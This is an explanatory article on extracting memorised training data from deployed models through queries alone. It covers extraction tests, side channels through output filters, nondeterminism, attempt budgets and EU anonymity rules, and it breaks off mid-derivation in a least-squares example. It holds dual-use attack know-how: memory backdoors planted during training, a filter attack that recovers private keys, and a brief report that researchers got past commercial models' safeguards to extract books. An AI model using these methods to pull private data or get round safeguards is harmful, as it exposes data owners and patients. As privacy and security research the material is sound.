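# Recovering training data from a deployed model by queries alone, and showing that it is authentic

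## What it means to recover a training sample

Training data extraction means recovering a machine-learning model's training data from the model itself. A developer may train a model on a private collection of texts, images or records and sell access to the model. The model's answers can still reproduce parts of the collection, exactly or almost exactly. This is a problem for patients whose hospital used their records, authors who never licensed their books, and companies that paid for data they hoped to keep private.

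The issue reached the courts in December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Its complaint set Times articles beside text that GPT-4 had produced from their opening lines, and the two matched for hundreds of words with a few scattered differences. OpenAI called this kind of prompting misuse. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, interpret the dispute as being about whether the copying takes place in the prompt or in the model, and they argue that it takes place in the model.

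### How a model comes to hold its training data

A generative model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing nodes joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs resemble the data. Training produces a very large set of weights that together make some outputs more probable than others, without storing documents as separate records.

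A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" highest. The program then uses a separate rule to pick one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

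That picking rule will matter a good deal. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature makes flatter or sharper. With y(v) for the logit of token v and T for the temperature,

P(v) = exp(y(v)/T) / Σ exp(y(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with logits 2 and 1. The first comes up 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Greedy decoding has a blind spot, however, which Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out: taking the likeliest token at each step does not always produce the likeliest text.

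This machinery does not separate general patterns from particular documents. If the weights give a high probability to each successive token of a newspaper article after its first sentence, the model can output the rest of the article when given that sentence. A model has memorised a specific training sample (one text, image or record from the training data) when its weights store the sample closely enough that someone could reproduce it from them. On this definition, memorisation happens during training. Output that reproduces a text is evidence of memorisation, but a memorised text stays in the weights even if no user ever prompts for it.

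The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this idea, writing that you could also read today's New York Times in a toothpick if you stared at exactly the right part of it, measured, and translated. He has a point, because a sufficiently elaborate prompt can itself contain the text. But instructions for reading the toothpick would have to be as detailed as the article, while the Times's prompts ran from a sentence to several paragraphs.

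A short prompt does not prove that the output was memorised either. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" with a 31-digit number. The question and answer may have been in the training data, but a model that can multiply would produce the same digits without them. They instead measure memorisation in bits, by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the subject. The more probable a text is under a model, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text using that model. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2^-120 and the model being tested gives it 2^-10, the tested model has memorised about 110 bits of the passage. Both models give the answer to 2^100 a high probability, so the difference is close to zero.

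The same measure explains why a model keeps only part of its data. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything the models retained had to be memorised. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, a real combination they mention, could store roughly one bit for every 520 tokens, so most of the text cannot be in it word for word. This is an extrapolation, but the margin is so wide that the exact figure hardly matters. On real text, the small models memorised until they were full and then relied increasingly on general patterns.

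A model memorises some training samples more readily than others. Repetition matters most. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that samples with few duplicates are seldom memorised, that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. Larger models memorise more, and timing also matters. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models built for studying memorisation, tested this by inserting passages at different stages of training. The finished model did not retain passages inserted only in the first quarter, while those inserted in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread over the whole run.

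Models seldom memorize a rare text, but they can. Hedderich (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied both rare and repeated sequences and attributed the need for repetition to forgetting. The rest of training pulls the weights away from the repeated sequences, so it takes more copies to keep them memorized. A famous novel, copied all over the web, is therefore far easier to recover than a medical record that appeared once. This is a problem for anyone trying to prove misuse of private data, because the text in dispute is often such a record.

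### Extraction and its neighbours

Extraction means getting a model to output a memorised training sample exactly or almost exactly. The usual test for text cuts a known training text in two, gives the model the opening (the prefix), and checks whether it produces the rest (the suffix). Each part is commonly 50 tokens long. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) illustrates the test with a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, where extraction succeeds if the model continues the prefix with Fitzgerald's own words.

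Training images can be recovered in a similar way. When researchers prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a slightly grainy copy of a photograph of her from its training set. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast this with a generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. Vader is easily recognisable, but the model was generalising, because no such picture existed for it to copy.

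The term "extraction" implies that the sample was in the training set. When that is unknown, "completion" is the safer term, because it means only that the model produced the known continuation of a text, for whatever reason. The distinction matters in practice. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes sequences with only one sensible continuation, such as a chapter index or a run of increasing numbers, which a model can reproduce perfectly even though they never appeared in training.

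In membership inference, the investigator already holds a sample and wants to judge whether it was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a patient's clinical record and a model trained on the records of people with a certain disease. Learning that the record was in the training data can reveal that the patient has the disease, even though the model never outputs any of the record.

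Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call membership inference a decision problem and data recovery a search problem. In theory, a perfect membership test would also solve the search problem, since one could try every possible sample until the test identified a member. But no membership test is perfect, and there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels.

Model inversion usually produces something other than a training sample. It typically targets a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and adjusts an artificial input until the classifier assigns it to a chosen category with high confidence. Early demonstrations on face recognition looked alarming because they produced a recognisable face. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in a separate survey that shares the title *SoK*, explain that each category in that model was a single person, so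 an average of the category still looked like somebody. When Shokri and colleagues ran inversion on a classifier of everyday objects, they recovered no training images. The result for "truck" was at best a vague likeness of the average truck, and most of the others were unrecognisable.

Reconstruction means computing training samples from a model's weights or outputs, without the model writing them out. For example, if a company publishes that ten employees earn 51,000 on average, someone who knows nine of the salaries, which total 450,000, can subtract that from 510,000 to find that the tenth is 60,000. Borja Balle and colleagues studied this kind of attack on trained models, where the attacker has every training record except one. Niv Haim and colleagues showed that the weights of certain simple networks are a combination of terms that each come from a training point, so one can work back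 from the weights to the points. Cooper and Grimmelmann instead use "reconstruction" for any means of getting the data out, including prompting, and *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* uses it for the template-following just described.

### Four conditions

Even true extraction can fall well short of what an attacker, or a wronged data owner, would want. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit, Weiss and Mirsky, 2024) lists several reasons. An outsider has no systematic way to locate memorised samples and so sends enormous numbers of queries. The model has memorised only a few samples, perhaps none of them useful, and the output may be incomplete or invented. The paper therefore examines whether an adversary can deterministically extract specific samples by querying a model, with "some guarantees that the recovered samples are authentic".

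They asked this about an adversary who had already interfered with training. Their answer was a memory backdoor, a function hidden in the model that returns a stored sample for each entry of a secret index. In the later conference version, Luzon and colleagues narrowed the setting to a malicious server in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without handing over their data. The question is worth asking more widely because a publisher or a patient facing an ordinary commercial model has the same needs but no backdoor.

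Recovering a training sample requires meeting four conditions. The sample must be specific, meaning that the outsider chooses an item before the first query and recovers that same item. Recovery must be certain, so the procedure has to return the item on every run. The outsider must use queries alone, sending inputs and reading outputs without seeing the weights. The result must also be shown to be authentic, which means that it matches a real training sample by a stated standard and that someone can demonstrate this. For text, the standard may be identical tokens, and for images it may be a maximum distance between the two pictures, though people still dispute what counts as a member of a training set.

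Any of these can fail while others hold. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had to generate 175 million images from an image model to find 50 memorised ones. The researchers could confirm that those 50 were authentic by comparing them with the training images. But they could not choose which memorised images the search would return, so someone looking for one particular photograph would most likely not have found it.

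A decoding method that always gives the same output can miss a known training text that sampling sometimes recovers. Hayes and colleagues gave a model the first 50 tokens of such a text. Greedy decoding matched the next 36 tokens, then chose a wrong token because the correct one ranked second, and it would make the same error on every attempt. Sampling produced the whole 50-token suffix 16.2% of the time.

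Researchers have also tried to recover whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) chose books by title, queried four commercial models, and compared the answers with the printed text. For two of the models, they first had to get past the service's safeguards. They recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from one model and about 4% of it from another. For most of the books they tried, they recovered 10% or less. They targeted specific books and used only queries, but nobody could have guaranteed how much text they would recover.

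An attacker who has the model's weights can more easily be certain that a recovered sample is authentic. In the Transpose Attack, an earlier method that Luzon and colleagues describe, the attacker tampers with training so that the model does its normal job when run forwards and returns stored images when run backwards. The attacker retrieves each image by its index, and the retrieval is deterministic. The method does not work with queries alone, because a customer of an online service cannot run the model backwards.

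Authenticity is the easiest condition to overlook, because a false result can look exactly like a true one. Suppose an outsider asks a model for the chapter list of a confidential manual, and greedy decoding returns "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3" on every attempt. Even if this consistent answer to a specific request matches the manual perfectly, the manual may not have been in the training data.

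External checks are of limited use in proving what a company trained on. Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can verify an extracted credit card number by external means. That is enough for a thief, but it shows only that the card exists. The model might have produced the digits by chance or learned them from a different document.

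## What an outsider can see and do with a deployed service

A company that sells access to a model decides how much information customers get with each answer. Some services return only the text, while others also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. An attack that uses these probabilities may fail on a service that returns only text. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, knows in advance and can do.

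### Levels of access

| Access | What the outsider gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | One category per input | Checking whether the model sorts a sample correctly |
| Text only | The finished answer | Comparing the answer with a known text |
| Top probabilities | The answer and the likeliest tokens at each step | Seeing how close the model came to choosing a different token |
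| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Computing the probability of any next token, however unlikely |
| Control of decoding | A choice of temperature or greedy decoding, and sometimes of the answer's first words | Repeating a test under fixed settings |
| Weights | The model itself | Running the model without the service's filters or limits |

The order is approximate, since a service may let customers set the temperature without showing them any probabilities.

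A label reveals little information. Each answer from a classifier with 100 categories carries at most log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits. An uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits, so even a perfect scheme for encoding the image in labels would need about 3,700 answers.

Seeing token probabilities mainly reduces the number of queries an outsider needs. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9, provided that the tokens before it are correct. The whole suffix then has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Someone who sees only sampled text would need 194 attempts on average to get the suffix once. Someone who can read the probability of every token can calculate the 0.5% from a single pass by multiplying them.

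Commercial services offer only part of this. OpenAI lets callers request log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) only for the text the model writes. If the answer departs from a known text at the tenth token, the list of likely tokens at that step may show the correct one in second place, but the later figures are for a different continuation. Availability also varies by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user obtained the top 20 tokens at each step from GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that those two models returned no probabilities when answers had to be in a fixed data format.

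Anthropic has been removing sampling controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), code written for an older small model can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, if it sets the temperature or restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. Anthropic tells developers to leave these settings out for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed on Amazon's cloud service for that model, released in June. An outsider therefore cannot request greedy decoding from these models.

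Fable 5.2 also rejects prefill, in which the caller writes the first words of the model's answer. Prefill would let a tester place a training prefix directly before the model's continuation, as in the standard extraction test. Without it, the tester must put the prefix in the user's message, and the model starts a new answer. Customers cannot turn off Fable 5.2's reasoning, the working text that a model may write before it answers. Haiku 5.5 omits that text from its responses unless the caller asks for a summary, so an answer can depend on words that the outsider neither wrote nor saw.

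These limits make testing harder but don't rule out extraction. Ahmed and colleagues recovered text from commercial models without logits or log probabilities.

### Four parties and what they know

Two people with the same access can be in very different positions, because one of them may already know much of the answer.

An outside user has an account and a budget, but usually no copy of the training data. A thief may know enough to write a prompt, such as a person's name or the standard opening of a form, but has nothing to compare the output with when the model returns a plausible record.

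A data owner seeking proof does have a copy. A publisher can compare an answer with the original word for word, and knows when the text appeared and where else it exists. But it doesn't know whether the company used the text, or which source the company took it from. A patient may be somewhere in between, knowing the diagnosis but never having seen the hospital's note.

Many companies fine-tune another company's base model, meaning that they train it further on their own data. If they do this on their own computers, the base model's supplier never sees that data, but it has the original weights and knows what it trained them on. It can send the same prompts to the original model and to the customer's service. A text that only the customer's service completes probably came from the fine-tuning data, or from something else the customer added, such as a searchable document store. Anyone can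 make this comparison if the base model's weights are public.

An insider has influenced the model's training but can later only query the model. Luzon and colleagues count as insiders people who alter the data, people who slip malicious code into a public software library, and staff of a platform that trains models for others. They assume that the insider cannot copy the data out directly, change the model's architecture or noticeably harm its normal performance. Later, the insider still knows about the hidden function and how to trigger it. The roles can overlap, because a data owner might plant such a function in its own data to catch unauthorised use.

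### Search, caches and other parts of the service

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that a service has more parts than the input-output function often assumed in studies of memorisation. Developers filter the training data, convert inputs into tokens, screen outputs and reject suspicious queries. Many services now also search the web or a collection of documents.

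Any of these parts can mislead a tester. For example, a refusal is not evidence that the model lacks a text. Anthropic attaches a category to some refusals, which lets a tester count those refusals separately from failed completions.

Search causes the opposite error, making copied text look memorised. Suppose a newspaper gives a chatbot the first sentence of an article and asks for the rest. If the service finds the article online and adds it to the model's input, the model may copy it out word for word, even if the article was never in the training data. Retrieval from a private document store has the same effect. A hospital's assistant that looks up patient notes can disclose a note that the model never trained on, which would be a serious leak but not evidence of training.

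The simplest remedy is to query the model through the developer interface without any search tools. Anthropic's customers can also switch off the tool that fetches web pages, after which any request that includes it fails. If search has to stay on, OpenAI lets callers request the sources of a web search and the results of a file search. A tester can then check whether the passage was among them, though this check relies on OpenAI's reporting.

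A publisher could independently test whether a service memorised an article or looked it up by changing a few distinctive words on the live page and repeating the query. If the answer contains the new wording, the service looked the page up. The old wording would point towards memorisation, although a search engine's stored copy could also explain it. The publisher could also try articles written after the model's training data ends. The model cannot have memorised these, so if the service reproduces them too, search is the likely reason.

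Testers can also contaminate their own results. Under a system Anthropic introduced in November 2026, the company keeps a conversation on its servers and the customer sends only the new messages. An article the tester pasted in earlier is then still part of the input, so each test needs a fresh conversation. Repeated tests can also mislead, because a company could store complete answers and return them again, making ten identical replies copies of one result. A prompt cache is different: it saves work on an input the service has already processed. OpenAI reports how many input tokens came from a prompt cache.

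The service may also change before anyone can repeat the test. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own interface two months later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested, was no longer available in Claude's chat interface by the time they published. Companies can also change filters or hidden instructions without notice, so a careful tester records the date, the exact model name, the settings and the complete response.

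### When a filter gives away the training data

Some parts of a service reveal more about the training data than the model does. Debenedetti and colleagues call these privacy side channels, and one of their examples is a filter meant to protect the data.

Suppose a company checks its model's output against the training set and blocks any match of 20 tokens or more. A 20-token passage that gets through cannot have been in the training set. If a passage doesn't appear, either the filter blocked it or the model was never going to write it. An attacker who can switch the filter off can tell which by comparing the output with and without it. If the filter is permanent, the attacker has to create a situation in which the model would almost certainly write the passage if nothing stopped it. If the passage still doesn't appear, that means it is in the training set, whether or not the model memorised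 it.

Recovering a secret is much harder than testing a guess, but the attacker can make it easier by guessing the secret in small parts. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, but someone who can test each digit separately needs at most 40 guesses. The same approach works on text, one token at a time.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. They built a filter from every 20-token sequence in the models' training data and added to it 1,000 private keys (secret files used to log in to computers) that the models had never trained on. The attack started from the standard header of a key file and recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries on average. The success rate was almost the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion weights, as one would expect if memorisation played no part.

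Individual tests were more than 99.9% accurate. With over 10,000 possible next tokens, that could still leave about ten false candidates at each step, but a wrong path soon reached a point where no next token matched.

This comes closer to showing that a result is authentic than ordinary extraction does, because the filter contains the training text itself. But private keys are an especially favourable case because they are random, so long matches hardly ever arise by chance. In ordinary prose, two documents may share a phrase of 19 tokens, and a passage that starts in one and switches to the other at that phrase would match the filter at every step without appearing in either. An attacker who prompts with the standard header also cannot choose whose key to recover.

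The keys experiment simulated a service, but the researchers also tested a real one, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which had a filter that users could turn off. They took dated changes to a popular open-source project and checked whether Copilot would produce the code with the filter on. It produced the code for every change made after October 2021, which suggested that its training data ended then. The filter appeared to look for approximate matches, so a blocked passage was weaker evidence than in the simulation.

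Removing duplicates from the training data can also open a side channel if the attacker can add data before training. The attacker submits a copy of a target image with a wrong label. If the developer deletes every copy of a duplicated image, the model can learn the wrong label only when the target was not already in the data. On a standard set of small images, this attack identified 98% of the targets that were in the data, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. A comparable attack on models trained without removing duplicates identified 4%. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in causes far more memorisation.

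They were less hopeful about repairing the output filter. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one sample can affect the model, does not help, because the filter still depends on the exact text. In 2023 they knew of only one widely deployed filter that checked output against the whole training set, Copilot's. Ahmed and colleagues recovered books in 2025, which suggests that the services they queried had no such filter, since it would have blocked long passages copied from the training data.

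### When a model counts as anonymous

European regulators have had to decide how much of this risk a company must rule out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so a developer has a strong reason to argue that its finished model contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that works for consistent application of the GDPR, considered this argument in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

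The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects a blanket exemption and calls for case-by-case assessment. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" that anyone could extract personal data about any person in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

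Restricting customers to queries is therefore not enough to make a model anonymous. The EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access and unintended disclosure as well, and it notes that output controls may not prevent direct extraction. Output controls can also expose data themselves, as the filter attack showed. Regulators may require tougher testing for a public model than for one that only employees can use. But passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

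The opinion also helps people, such as patients, who cannot recover their own records. A company that claims its model is anonymous has to document why. If the regulator investigates and cannot confirm that the protections work, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

In July 2026 the EDPB issued more detailed guidance in draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and invited comments until 30 October. The draft explains that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can find out. It lists possible attackers, including rogue employees, a person's friends, investigative journalists and cybercriminals. Under the draft, contract terms do not count as a legal prohibition, so a company could not rely on terms of use that forbid extraction. A companion draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines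 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers the earlier stage of data collection and suggests filtering out personal data or replacing it with synthetic data.

Under the EDPB's draft on anonymisation, prompting a model for new information about a particular person may breach anonymity, but only if the result is reliable enough to act on. In one of the draft's examples, someone infers the salaries of a whole workforce and gets only one right, with no way to tell which. The EDPB does not count this as effective identification. A thief with one real record among many invented ones would likewise be unable to tell which was real.

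The draft also separates personal information from general knowledge. If someone infers from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, the inference does not depend on data about Connor. Where nobody can trace how a system reached a result, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the system, one produced with the person's records and one without. If only the first version supports the inference, the inference relies on those records. For a large model, this comparison could require retraining, and an outsider with query-only access has neither the training set nor the second model.

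## What "deterministic" recovery means and when it is possible

Luzon and colleagues asked whether an adversary could extract training samples "deterministically". That word can mean at least three things. A service is repeatable if the same query always returns the same output. A recovery procedure is guaranteed if it is sure to return the sample named in advance. A solution is unique if only one possible training sample fits all the observations.

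One of these properties can hold without the others. A service that refuses every request is perfectly repeatable but recovers nothing. Someone who samples hundreds of answers may be almost sure to get the text they want at some point, even though the answers keep changing. If someone knows the average of ten salaries and nine of the salaries, only one value is possible for the tenth, and no model is involved.

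### Why identical queries get different answers

In practice, a service's answers to the same prompt vary even at temperature zero, though greedy decoding should make them repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent it "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

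The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the processor groups its additions. The logits for one customer's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. This rarely matters, but if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output then follows from a different token. Thinking Machines Lab found that the hardware gives the same result each time it runs the same calculation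 on the same batch, but customers can't see or choose whose requests share their batch.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how close the top two logits have to be for batching to change the top token in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. They ran a small open model through 32,640 prediction steps, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, and in every case the top two logits had been within 0.05 of each other. When they ran the texts one at a time again, nothing changed.

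A rate of 62 in 32,640 is 0.19%, but one change can alter everything after it. If each step independently had that chance of a change, about 9% of 50-token suffixes and 53% of 400-token answers would contain one. In a separate test on mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed between single and batched runs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reduced this to 38.1% by training the model to prefer its first choice more strongly, which made it somewhat less accurate.

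Strongly memorised text is probably less vulnerable to this variation. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models 50 times on the same exam questions and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, but a given change in the logits has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. With two competing tokens, widening the gap between their logits by 0.05 raises a probability of 50% to 51.2%, but one of 99% only to 99.05%. A model that has memorised a passage well gives nearly every token in it a probability close to 1. In a weakly memorised passage, the variation could even help an outsider, because a correct token in a close second place might come first in some batches.

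Reasoning makes answers less repeatable, since a near tie between tokens can occur anywhere in the long reasoning text before the answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these setups, answer length on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens for one reasoning model, and about 200 for a model of similar size that did not reason first. This makes Claude Fable 5.2 harder to test, because customers can't turn off its reasoning.

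Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws used in sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not remove the effect of batches. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested thousands of completions from OpenAI's interface with fixed seeds and found that they still diverged occasionally, mostly at a small number of token positions.

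The company running the model can fix the problem. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the grouping of additions, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), such programs have begun to adopt these methods. The company can also calculate with 32-bit numbers, which removed all the changes in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batch test but takes roughly twice the memory. A company could switch on such a mode for a court-ordered test, but an ordinary customer can't.

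Customers can only check repeatability by sending the same query again, and getting the same answer does not prove that answers will always match. Someone who read the first 103 tokens of 50 answers about Feynman would have had about a 67% chance of seeing no variation. Agreement can also depend on input length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had no effect on one model's calculations for 512-token inputs, but with 384-token inputs, batches of 8 or 16 changed the results at about half of all steps.

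### How many attempts a named sample takes

A perfectly repeatable service can repeat the same mistake forever. Greedy decoding would have done this on the passage that Hayes and colleagues could recover by sampling 16.2% of the time. They therefore measure extraction by how many attempts it takes. If each independent attempt produces the correct suffix with probability p, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the suffix appears at least once with probability

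1 − (1 − p)^n.

To raise this to a chosen level q, the outsider needs

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p).

Over a 50-token suffix, small differences in each token's probability have a large effect on p. In the table, every token in the suffix has the same probability, given the correct tokens before it.

| Probability per token | Probability of the whole suffix | Attempts for 95% | Attempts for 99.9% |
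|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 7 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 580 | 1,337 |
| 0.70 | 0.00000002 | about 167 million | about 384 million |

In the second row, stopping after 194 attempts, the average number needed, gives only a 63% chance of having seen the suffix. More attempts raise the chance, but it never reaches 100% unless p is exactly 1. A "guarantee" here therefore means that the risk of failure has been reduced to an agreed level. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the predicted and observed rates agreed.

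Lowering the temperature can help more than making many more attempts. Suppose two tokens compete at every step and the correct one has a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, which raises the probability to about 0.988. The chance of getting the whole suffix in one attempt rises from 0.5% to 54%, so a 95% chance of getting it at least once takes four attempts instead of 580. Lowering the temperature helps only when the correct token is the more likely one. If it has a probability of 0.4, halving the temperature reduces that to 0.31. Customers can't lower the temperature where the service fixes it at 1.

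Hayes and colleagues applied their measure to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of the training data of the open Pythia models. On the model with 2.8 billion weights, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the suffixes, while sampling reached 9.04% with enough attempts. On the model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Tests that rely on greedy decoding can therefore miss most of what an attacker could extract by sampling many times. With few attempts, however, sampling might extract less than greedy decoding. At a required success rate of 99.9% for each email, sampling on the smaller model needed more than 169 attempts to match greedy decoding.

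The researchers tested whether so many attempts would let the model produce almost any email by luck, using 10,000 spam emails that it had not trained on. After 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of the unseen suffixes reached a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the suffixes from the training data.

All these figures assume that someone can recognise the right answer. At p = 0.005, a thief with no copy of the original would get about three correct suffixes in 580 attempts, among about 577 wrong ones. At p = 0.36, the correct suffix would probably be the most frequent output, but an output may also be frequent because it is predictable, like a list of numbered chapters.

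An outsider also rarely knows p. With only the output text, which is all that Ahmed and colleagues had, one can only estimate p by repeating the query. After 100 straight failures, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3%. A suffix with p = 0.005 would produce 100 straight failures about 60% of the time, but would eventually appear if the queries continued. Ahmed and colleagues' headline results for the first Harry Potter novel each describe a single run, with different settings for each model. They show how much text each run extracted, but are little evidence of how often another run would do as well.

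### Near-copies and realistic budgets

An exact match is sometimes too strict a test. If a model reproduces a page of a novel with different spacing around a dash, most people would still call it a copy. But one wrong digit makes a recovered bank account number useless. The tester therefore has to choose a tolerance that suits the data.

Counting near-copies takes a lot of computation because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token suffix in at most two places. Another method is to sample many continuations and count the near-copies among them. If near-copies have a combined probability of 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026).

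Their lower-compute method follows several promising continuations at once. Starting from the prefix, the program extends each partial text with each of the 40 most likely next tokens, calculates the probability of each result, and keeps the 20 most probable. It repeats this until the last token, where it keeps every candidate, giving up to 800 complete suffixes. The tester then adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The true probability of a near-copy is at least this total, and may be higher because the search discards some paths. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

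For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the open model Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix, and the search showed at least a 71.6% chance of a near-copy. Across 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of another open model, OLMo 2 32B, the method found that 2.57% had at least a 0.001 chance of being reproduced nearly word for word, and 1.42% had at least that chance of being reproduced exactly. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% exactly. Rates were near zero on Wikipedia text from after the training period.

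Cooper and colleagues call their lower bound deterministic, meaning that repeating the search gives the same number. An ordinary user of the model would still get a near-copy only some of the time. The method requires the original text and next-token probabilities for continuations that the tester chooses, so the tester usually needs the model's weights.

Very low probabilities can be evidence of memorisation, although they are no use for recovery. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared books in a model's training data with newer books by the same authors. They count a passage as memorised if the model gives it a higher probability than anything in the newer book, even when that probability is as low as 10^-21. Producing such a passage with 95% certainty would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand per second would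 take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

They therefore propose reserving "extractable memorization" for text that passes this comparison and that a fixed procedure would almost certainly produce within a realistic number of queries. For *The Da Vinci Code* and the open model Llama 3.1 70B, they found that 68.5% of the book was memorised, but only 12.3% could be recovered exactly within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if near-copies count. An author suing over the whole book might care most about the first figure, while the other two matter more to someone trying to recover a particular page. The 100,000 attempts are for each passage, so recovering a book this way would take many times that number of queries.

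### When only one record fits the answers

Some models let an outsider calculate a missing record without any guessing. Suppose a company fits a straight line to three records, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 2), and sells predictions from it. It uses least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared residuals. A residual is the difference between a record's actual y and the line's prediction. The result is

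f(x) = 9/7 + (2/7)x.

An attacker knows the first two records, knows that exactly one is missing, and knows that the company used least squares. The attacker queries the model and gets f(0) = 9/7 and f(1) = 11/7. These two values determine the line, so the attacker has effectively obtained the model's weights through queries alone.

At the best-fitting line, the residuals must add up to zero. Otherwise, moving the line slightly up or down would improve the fit. They must also add up to zero after multiplying each by its x, or else tilting the line would improve it. The two known residuals are

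1 − 9/7 = −2/7 and 2 − 11/7 = 3/7.

They add up to 1/7, so the missing residual is −1/7. The second condition then gives

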